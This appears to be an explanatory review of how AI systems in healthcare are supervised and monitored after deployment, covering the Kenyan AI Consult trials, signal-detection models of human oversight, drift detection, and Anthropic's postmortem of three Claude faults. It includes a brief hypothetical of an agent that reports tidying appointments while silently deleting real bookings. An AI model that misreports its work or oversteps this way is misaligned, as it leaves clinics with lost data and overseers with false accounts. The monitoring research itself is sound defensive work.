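*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* comes closer to ordinary use because it draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. The researchers scored each reply twice, once in isolation and once against the information about the user available to the model, because a medicine that suits most adults may harm someone who mentioned a pregnancy the week before. Including this information makes the scoring a better test of the reply,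 but what the user did next remains unknown.

Syfrah describes a trial, registered as NCT07250516, that is more like a repeat of the Oxford experiment. It randomly assigns lay people to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their diagnoses and decisions about care.

Even people who recognise good advice may not follow it. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the experiments on whether people follow chatbots' health advice mostly measured what people intended to do, and seldom what they did. The two can differ, as an experiment about money illustrates. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another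 person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. People may hold firmer views about charity than about a medical symptom, so the result does not directly apply to medicine, but it is a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys as a measure of effect.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Trained users should find it easier to describe a case and judge the answer. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the rest. The gap was largest for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of the assisted students and none of the others identified. However, the students worked on set cases, without the pressure of waiting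 patients.

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, examined AI assistance under those conditions. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats conditions ranging from coughs to high blood pressure. A program called AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer may open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can reject the advice.

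*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the next steps, and taking them back was awkward. The final version runs a check whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on.

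Testing with clinicians exposed problems that grading the model's answers would have missed. The software treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving a field, so each acknowledgement triggered another check and sometimes another alert. When officers saw nothing on the screen, they waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. Managers who sat in on consultations found that the system had become too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

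Penda set the thresholds by putting examples of green, yellow and red cases into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs always produced a red alert, because a diagnosis without them is unsafe. At first, gaps in the patient's history also produced red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but officers could not have recorded that much history for every patient, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics did not have.

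Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The study's main analysis begins in March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Independent physicians who did not know about AI Consult rated the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 49% of their visits had a treatment error, compared with about 57% for clinicians without it.

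In the first month the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, which could have been chance. Penda ran the model silently for the officers without the tool, and those who saw the alerts left almost as many red ones unresolved. From March, managers and respected colleagues coached the officers with the tool, discussed cases where an alert had helped, and told each officer how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that saw no alerts. Korom and colleagues attribute the larger effect to this campaign. But Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so the campaign probably does not explain all of the improvement.

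*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began in the same network four days after that study ended. The trial counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

| | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
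|---|---|---|
| Patients or visits | 39,849 | 9,691 |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with AI Consult, 2.0% without; no significant difference |
| Promotion by managers | Coaching, peer champions, individual rankings | No added incentives or enforcement |
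| Median time per visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly lower for officers without the tool, but individual clinics split their patients very unevenly between the two groups. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the group with the tool, while another supplied 24 and 329. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

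### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

Despite their different headlines, both studies found better notes with AI Consult, and neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the trial, as in the earlier study, officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better after eight days, a difference that was also not significant.

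Most mistakes in these clinics do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, but treatment failed in only 2% of the trial's control group. A cough, for example, usually clears up even if the patient was given an antibiotic they didn't need. If 13% fewer treatment errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect that difference. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a 50% fall.

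Officers also left much of the advice unused. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Visit times are consistent with officers leaving advice unused. In the earlier study, officers with the tool spent over three minutes longer on a typical visit, mostly in visits with many checks. In the trial, the median visit length was the same in both groups, although the two studies may have measured time differently.

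Low use cannot be the whole explanation, because patients did not report significantly better results during the managers' campaign either. The notes may also have improved more than the care did. The program reads notes, so an officer can meet its requirements by writing more. Korom and colleagues found a hint of this. GPT-4.1's grading of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' grading showed 13%. A model may overrate notes that officers wrote with another model's help. In the trial, officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, though they spent about 15 cents less per patient on them.

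The trial may also have underestimated the effect, because some officers in its control group had probably just spent weeks learning from the alerts in the earlier study, and officers may have learned from colleagues in the same clinic. Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect measure. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, presumably because the first group got the pills they wanted.

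The small number of failures is enough to explain why the trial found no significant effect. The evidence on the alerts suggests the effect was also smaller than it could have been. A clinic that buys such a system can reasonably expect better records, but it would need results from a much larger trial before expecting healthier patients.

### Supervision as signal detection

An officer who reads a red alert is supervising the model, because the officer decides whether to accept its advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats this supervision as signal detection, or picking out a meaningful signal from noise. Supervisors look for cues that something is wrong and intervene when the evidence seems strong enough. The cue has to be available in time, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the skill, the authority and a practical way to act.

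An alert can fail to reach the clinician at all. In the first weeks of Penda's rollout, an infant died after AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The software did not yet display alerts reliably or record whether anyone had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

A simple model separates a supervisor's ability to spot errors from their willingness to act. Suppose that each output gives the supervisor an impression of wrongness, x. Correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones average d′, and both vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the easier it is to tell them apart. The supervisor intervenes when x is above a threshold c. If a share p of outputs is wrong, and accepting a wrong output is k times as bad as overruling a correct one, the threshold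 with the least expected harm is

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(kp)]/d′.

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| Supervisor | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Correct outputs overruled (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cues (d′ = 1.5), both mistakes equally bad | 6 | 3 |
| Weak cues (d′ = 1.5), a missed error 19 times as bad | 39 | 215 |
| Strong cues (d′ = 3), both mistakes equally bad | 35 | 6 |

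The supervisor in the first row misses 44 of 50 errors, though not through laziness. When the system is right 95% of the time and the cues are weak, accepting nearly every output produces the fewest mistakes. A manager who demands more vigilance can move this supervisor to the second row, where they catch most of the errors but also overrule 215 correct outputs. With better cues, the supervisor catches nearly as many errors and overrules only 6 correct outputs. These cues might include an accurate estimate of uncertainty, the source behind a claim, or a comparison with a result from elsewhere.

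In the model, supervision also gets harder as the system improves. When p falls, the best threshold rises, and the supervisor catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. Real supervisors do worse than this because they get tired. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly.

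Penda's colours are useful but far from perfect cues. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. An officer who relied on the green tick would have overlooked many mistakes, and one who resolved every red alert would sometimes have changed a sound plan. The trial's 91.8% does not show that officers were wrong whenever they ignored advice, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. The panel's verdict on the officers' decisions is stronger evidence that they ignored too much.

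### Too much trust and too little

Supervisors can fail in two opposite ways. With automation bias, they accept the machine's output even when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. With alert fatigue, they ignore alarms after too many false or unimportant ones. The overall rate at which people follow advice cannot distinguish either failure from good judgement. Suppose a system's advice is right 92% of the time, and a clinician follows 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. The clinician follows the system in 89% of cases, close to the 92% that perfect judgement would produce, but hardly distinguishes good advice from bad and lets through four in five of the system's errors.

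Researchers therefore need separate figures for how users respond to right and wrong advice, and examples of wrong advice are hard to collect. Of the 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial, the panel rated only 42 as at all unsafe or inappropriate, which is too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians follow bad advice. Experimenters can plant errors, provided no patient's care depends on the answer.

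Several well-known results suggest that users trust AI too little, or trust it in the wrong cases. Bean and colleagues cite one experiment in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. Accepting every answer would have matched the AI's performance, so the doctors must have rejected good answers or never obtained them. It would also have let through every error the AI made, though such errors harm no patients when the test uses X-rays or written cases.

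Alert fatigue was a constant concern at Penda. AI Consult returned about seven and a half responses per visit, and at first 45% of visits had at least one check whose first result was red. The traffic lights kept most responses from interrupting anyone. Officers gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they chose to rate in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% later, after Penda had revised the instructions. Some officers still complained. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Officers who get alerts like these learn that red may mean nothing. The officers with the most unresolved red alerts improved at first under the managers' campaign and then slipped back. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that these officers may have lost interest.

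Supervisors also influence the system they are supposed to check. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 57% on its own to 92% with context from an expert. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, rose from about 78% to 89% on its high setting. But the paper also reports that clinicians' input steered models towards harmful recommendations. If a doctor mentions a suspicion and the model agrees, its agreement is not independent confirmation. When the model is meant to give a second opinion, it is safer to get its answer before sharing one's own.

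### Whether supervisors keep their skills

People who let a system do their thinking may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Agweyu and colleagues raise this danger for AI Consult and call for research into designs that keep clinicians reasoning for themselves. In signal-detection terms, a loss of skill reduces d′, the supervisor's ability to distinguish errors from correct output, so more errors look normal even if the supervisor's threshold for flagging them stays the same.

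The quality-improvement study suggests the opposite, at least over eleven weeks. The share of visits with a red result on a first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. The first check of a diagnosis runs before the officer has seen any advice on it. Korom and colleagues conclude that the officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. Officers may partly have learned to write records that pass the program's checks, although the independent physicians also found fewer errors in their notes.

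A stronger test would hide the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks while the program kept running in the background, then have physicians compare these users' decisions with those of officers who had never used it. Better decisions by the experienced officers would suggest that they had learned something lasting, while worse decisions would show the clinic how vulnerable it was to an outage. Results after eleven weeks are weak evidence about people who train with such a tool from the first day, because they may never learn to make these decisions without it.

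AI Consult probably protects against the loss of skill because the officer examines the patient and writes down a diagnosis before the model comments, and so still practises at every visit. If a program proposed the diagnosis first, the officer would only check it.

### Approving what an agent does

Agents put ordinary users in the supervisor's position, since an agent may ask for permission before it deletes a file or sends a message. Each request works like an alert, and almost all are harmless. Suppose that one request in 200 is harmful and that the user sees only weak cues (d′ = 1.5). By the formula above, a user who considers a needless refusal as bad as a harmful approval should approve almost everything, and will catch the harmful request less than 1% of the time. A user cautious enough to catch it 77% of the time would also refuse about 45 of the 199 harmless requests, and few people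 would keep using an agent if they had to refuse it that often.

Asking users to approve fewer requests can make their answers more useful. If software cleared the routine requests and sent the user ten, including the harmful one, the same cautious user would refuse only about two harmless requests. But the filter can also miss harmful requests. If it sends 95% of them to the user, the filter and user together catch about 73%. Penda's yellow bell and red pop-up follow the same principle by reserving interruptions for the cases most likely to need them.

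Users can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This saves time, but the user has to notice the problem before the agent completes the step. Penda rejected alerts at the pharmacy door because the officer had already spoken to the patient by then, and interrupting an agent after it has sent an email is also too late. This approach suits work the user can undo, such as edits to a saved document, while payments and deletions need approval in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that real-time supervision may be infeasible where several agents interact, since the fault may lie in their combined behaviour and not in any one step.

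Companies can easily count approvals and interruptions, but the counts are hard to interpret. An approval rate of 99% would be right if one in a hundred of the agent's requests were harmful and users refused exactly those. Frequent interruptions may mean that users are alert, that the agent performs poorly, or that users have changed their minds about the task. To find out whether approval protects anyone, a tester has to insert known harmful requests into a safe copy of the user's work and count how many the user stops. The test also has to include a normal amount of harmless work, because people who expect one request in ten to be harmful will read more carefully than usual.

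## Detecting failures after deployment

Users and supervisors can react only to what appears on their screens, but many failures begin earlier. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to draft replies to patients' messages, and a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. Software collects her records, a language model writes a reply, and a nurse checks it before sending it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, divides such a system into five layers. The table traces the patient's message through them.

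| Layer | What happens | What the clinic can log | What can fail without an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Software fetches the patient's list of medicines | Missing fields, wrong formats, age of the data | The list is a day old and lacks the new tablets |
| Model | The model drafts a reply | Model version, full input, reply | The draft reads well but is wrong |
| Agent steps | The model searches a database of drug interactions | Each search and its result | The search misspells the drug, finds nothing, and the draft reports no danger |
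| Servers | Computers run the model | Response times, error counts, which machine did the work | Some machines have a faulty setting and produce worse text at normal speed |
| Application | The nurse reads, edits and sends the draft | Edits, time before sending, the patient's next message | The screen cuts off the last line, which held the warning |

Each fault could lead to the same harmful reply, telling the patient that ibuprofen is safe for her. To find the fault, the clinic has to give every message a number that stays with it through all five layers, so that staff can compare the five records. None of the 94 sources monitors all five layers, and only eight monitor four. The most commonly reported difficulty is working out which component caused a fault. Rao and colleagues also list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem.

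Simple counts in the first layer are still useful. Kopanitsa tracked how often inputs were missing, late or unavailable in the four hospital systems described earlier, because a change in how staff record data can alter a model's inputs even when the patients are the same.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

The inputs to a system can drift, for instance when a retirement home opens near the clinic and more messages come from older patients. The correct answer to a given input can also change, which researchers call concept drift. For example, if ibuprofen is discovered to be dangerous with a certain tablet, a reply that was correct before the discovery is now wrong for the same message.

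Changes in inputs are easier to measure, because nobody needs to know the correct answers. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each group now, aᵢ, with the share expected from past data, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ).

| Age group | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 30% | −0.2 × −0.511 = 0.102 |
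| 40 to 64 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 |
| **Total** | | | **0.24** |

The difference and the logarithm are both positive for a group that grows and both negative for a group that shrinks, so their product is positive either way and every change adds to the total. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. This clinic's value is just below the threshold for a large change, but the thresholds are conventions and have no fixed connection to harm.

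Chance alone can also raise the index. With ten groups and a large set of past data, the PSI of n new cases averages about 9/n when nothing has changed. It would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time in batches of 100, and about 2% of the time in batches of 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which compared five detectors on census records, similarly found that PSI gives frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200. Even with batches of 200, a team that watches 50 inputs would get nearly one false alarm per check on average.

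A genuine shift in the inputs does not necessarily make the decisions worse. The clinic's assistant may answer older patients just as well, or better. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested this with a model that detects tumours in images of tissue. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Guan and Zhou then ran the unchanged model on images from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, in 20 batches of 5,000 images per hospital.

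| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, two common measures | about 25 times normal variation | about 25 times normal variation |
| Input shift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUROC | down about 0.25 | up 0.03 to 0.05 |

Every measure of input shift would have set off an alarm at both hospitals, and one measure was higher at the hospital where the model did better. These measures track how far the images have shifted, not whether the model performs worse on them. The 20 batches from each hospital are not independent, so the experiment amounts to two cases. They show that the same alarm can accompany a serious drop in performance or no drop, but not how often each happens.

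Guan and Zhou also suggest monitoring the model's confidence. At the first new hospital, its estimated probabilities of a tumour clustered around 50%, while at the second they were more spread out. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and here it distinguished the harmful shift from the harmless one. It would not help in the ibuprofen example, where the model would give its outdated answer as confidently as before.

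Decisions can also get worse without triggering an alarm on the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that monitoring inputs gives no signal if only their relation to the outcome changes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates this by gradually altering that relation in simulated data. The model's positive predictive value fell substantially, yet none of the three kinds of input monitor tested raised a reliable alarm. One produced occasional alerts, but it had also done so before anything changed.

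In real data, inputs and outcomes tend to change together. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than five million people by their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. Several offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. The positive predictive value for that group fell from 18.3% with the 2016 scores to 14.3% with the 2020 scores, which meant 18,288 more false positives. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, mostly during the pandemic. Kolla and colleagues rebuilt the score without the inputs they suspected of causing the decline, but its performance still fell by at least as much.

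The published rates suggest why the score's positive predictive value fell. The share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score still flagged a tenth of veterans and caught about 48% of cases in both periods. With sensitivity and the number of flags unchanged, the drop in cases alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. An alarm on the inputs would have gone off at about the right time, but investigators would have looked at the wrong cause.

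### What an input alarm is good for

Input alarms are most useful as a reason to check the model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, recommend using them to decide when to pay experts to label new cases. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after the start of COVID-19. A detector that tracked both the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, while the model's average AUROC for 14 conditions hardly changed. That average can hide worse performance on one condition, so its stability was not a good reason to ignore the alarm.

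The same detector was much more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it never reliably detected a rise in the share of men, however large. A small provider may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, and many patients will have passed through the system by then.

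The period being compared also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri and colleagues, whose Toronto detector missed the change of troponin test, found no overall shift when they treated the pandemic as one block, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. They then used such alarms to trigger retraining on recent patients, which improved the model's predictions during the pandemic. The alarms were useful in this case because the researchers also had the outcomes and could confirm that the updated model was better.

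### Late and missing outcomes

A hospital usually has to wait for those outcomes. The veterans' score for December cannot be checked against outcomes until March, so a fault that began on 1 December could affect three months of scores before the first complete results arrived. An organisation may never learn some outcomes. A patient may go to another hospital, and a bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

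Staff have to distinguish a real decline in performance from chance variation. They can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures from normal. Suppose reviewers usually find 10 errors in a weekly sample of 100 replies. Each week the team subtracts 12 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. Weeks with 13, 14, 12 and 15 errors bring the total to 1, 3, 3 and 6. If the alarm is set at 5, it goes off in the fourth week, even though no single week was far outside the range expected by chance.

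*KAISEN* (2026) shows that this sensitivity can bring false alarms. It applied a CUSUM chart to a fairness measure that compares a risk model's performance for commercially insured patients with its performance for patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It then inserted 48 artificial shifts. At one threshold, the chart detected 40 of them after about 3,000 patients on average, with 27 false alarms. A higher threshold removed the false alarms in one group of patients but lengthened the delay. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold, because the right one depends on how much harm a late alarm does and how much work a false alarm creates. A hospital that scores 30 patients a day would need 100 days to reach 3,000, plus the wait for their outcomes.

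### When a successful alert looks like a failing one

Even complete outcome data can mislead, because people act on the alerts. Suppose that 100 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes, and that an alert flags 60 of them. Its sensitivity on past records is 60%. Once the hospital uses the alert, staff treat those 60 patients and prevent 30 of them from deteriorating. Of the 70 patients who still deteriorate, 30 were flagged, so measured sensitivity falls to 30/70, or 43%, although the alert has not changed. If treatment had worked for all 60, measured sensitivity would be zero.

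This feedback effect also distorts other measures. If the alert also sounds for 140 patients who would have been fine, its positive predictive value appears to fall from 30% (60/200) to 15% (30/200). *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the effect can make a model seem to overestimate risk, for example when doctors prevent the dangerously low blood pressure that the model predicted. This could explain some of the fall in calibration slope that Kopanitsa reported for a deterioration model.

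A harmful model can also appear accurate. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will do badly after an operation, and surgeons therefore stop operating on them. If the patients die of the untreated disease, the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group in this way while still ranking patients well by risk. It also shows that a model which is well calibrated before and after release is useless for making decisions, because its use has changed nothing. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could therefore withdraw a helpful alert and keep a harmful one.

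Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) compare several remedies in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The most direct is to withhold the alert for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. In the example above, estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 patients who deteriorate while the alert is withheld. The alert would have caught about 55 of them, and treatment would have saved about 28. Few hospitals could justify withholding the alert once staff rely on it. A silent trial before release gives the same information without depriving patients of an alert already in use.

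Hospitals can instead track the outcome they care about, such as deaths on the ward. This is cheap and measures the benefit directly, but it does not show whether the model still works. Deaths may stay level because staff ignore correct alerts or no treatment helps, and they may fall for unrelated reasons, such as the end of winter.

Another proposal is to add the treatment to the model as an input. This works only if the records contain every reason doctors treated some patients and not others, and they rarely do. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger, as the first Epic sepsis model did with antibiotics. It would then give higher risk estimates to patients whom treatment had saved.

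Ansari and colleagues' own method estimates how many bad outcomes the alert prevented and adds them back. In the example, the hospital recorded 70 patients who deteriorated, 40 of them without an alert. If it knows that the alert saved 30, the corrected sensitivity is

1 − 40/(70 + 30) = 60%.

The result is accurate only if the estimate of lives saved is accurate. An estimate of 15 patients would give 53%, and an estimate of 45 would give 65%. In simulations, the method recovered the true figures. When the alert raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%.

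Many hospitals would not meet the method's conditions, which those simulations did. The model must make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence staff only through its alerts. CHARTwatch meets neither condition, because it scores patients hourly and emails nurses. The hospital must also know how well the treatment works, which it has to infer from records in which doctors chose whom to treat.

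If the alert affects only the patients for whom it sounds, the number of patients who deteriorate without an alert needs no correction for the alert's effect. In the example, that number is still 40 after release. A hospital can therefore track this number, and a rise would show that something had changed, although the change could be in the patients rather than the model.

### Sampling and grading a chatbot's replies

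Developers have no record of what most chatbot replies led to. A user who gets bad advice may close the window without reporting it, so the developer has to judge the reply itself. Reading every reply costs too much, and a small random sample will often miss a rare failure, as tests before release often do.

Developers are more likely to find failures if they check suspicious replies more often, such as those that drew a complaint or triggered a filter that takes little compute. To estimate the overall failure rate, they then weight each checked reply by one divided by its chance of being chosen. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day. The filter flags 2,000 of them, and the developer checks them all and finds 50 failures. The developer also checks a random 1% of the rest and finds one more failure, which represents about 100. The estimate is therefore about 150 failures, two thirds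 of which are extrapolated from a single reply. Without the random sample, the developer would have reported 50 failures and not known that the filter had missed any.

Automated graders do most of the checking and make the errors already described. Their accuracy can also change over time. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses a grader that scores the notes of an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical consultations. The grader may have drifted if its scores stay level while clinicians who audit random notes find more without follow-up instructions. The paper proposes using a CUSUM to track how often the clinicians and the grader disagree. An alarm would not show whether the grader or the clinicians are at fault, and the scribe or the mix of patients may have changed instead. Switching off a grader that blocks dangerous outputs may be unsafe, so the paper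 advises checking the fallback beforehand.

Even a stable grader checks only what its instructions mention. If they cover accuracy and tone, its scores may not change when the scribe starts copying old examination findings into new notes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that changes what it checks for as notes arrive. Checking for many possible changes would normally produce many false alarms, which the method controls with a betting game.

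Before each new note, the program picks a feature that may have become more common, such as a copied finding, and bets part of an imaginary sum that the note will have it. Suppose that 10% of past notes have the feature and the program bets half the sum. A new note with the feature multiplies the sum by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.45, and a note without it multiplies the sum by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the sum doesn't grow on average, whichever feature the program picks. If half the notes now have the feature, the sum typically grows by about 17% per note and passes 1,000 times its starting value after about 43 notes.

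Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, so the program starts a new stake at every note and adds up the results. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 notes apart on average, provided the set of past notes is large enough. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 30 past notes were enough. On three real datasets of text and images, including notes from an AI scribe in use, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. The guarantee about false alarms assumes that the notes are independent, which is doubtful if one doctor dictates twenty in a row. Like the PSI, the method only detects a change, and people must decide whether it matters.

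### Reading everything an agent did

An agent's final message may not show how it reached the result. An agent that tidies a clinic's appointments may report that it has removed all duplicates, while the log shows that it also deleted three real bookings. Checking each step separately can also miss failures. The clinic may allow an agent to read the patient list and to email a supplier, but an agent that reads the list and then sends the email may leak medical records. Reviewers therefore need every tool call and its result, in order. Naveed and colleagues list other faults that only the sequence reveals, such as loops, invalid instructions to a tool and unfinished tasks.

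Failures are hard to detect in long sequences of steps. If an agent takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about a third of its sessions will contain an error. Many of these errors are harmless because the agent notices and corrects them, so a grader that flags every mistake would make the serious ones hard to find. The open problems listed in the review include automatically detecting violations across many steps and the time and cost of reading a model's written reasoning.

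The logs also contain whatever users typed, including secrets and medical details. To limit access, a company can have a model write a short description of each conversation without names, group similar descriptions, and show staff only groups that include many different users. An employee could then learn that several hundred people had complained of garbled replies this week without reading what any of them wrote. But if a group must include at least 100 users, staff would not see a fault that endangers 40 people. Summaries also usually omit the exact wording that an engineer needs to reproduce a fault. Naveed and colleagues found little work on these problems, and they list the safe logging of personal information as unsolved.

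### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, but these complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. The company opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, describes the faults in unusual detail.

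| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September, reaching most platforms by 16 September |
| A wrong setting on servers with one type of chip | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| A change to the way Claude picks its next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | The most likely word sometimes vanished from the options, mainly in Haiku 3.5 | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

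The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spreads traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user's next request was likely to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The other two faults were active in the same week and caused different symptoms on different models. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a change that seemed ordinary.

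Anthropic's tests had missed all three failures. It relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance figures, spot checks by engineers, and releases to a small group first. Anthropic says these did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also says it had relied too much on noisy tests.

An average can easily hide such a fault, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose that Claude normally passes 80% of some quality check, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall pass rate drops by 0.16 percentage points, and a team would need about a million graded replies from before the fault and another million from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% are affected, about 2,500 from each period would be enough. If the team compared replies by type of server, it would need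 only about 80 from each type, whatever share of requests was affected. To do this, someone has to think of making the comparison, and the log has to record which server handled each request.

The compiler fault was harder to reproduce. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its system occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but it had been masking a deeper fault. Whether that fault appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same request could work once and fail the next time, so a passed test was weak evidence that the fault was absent.

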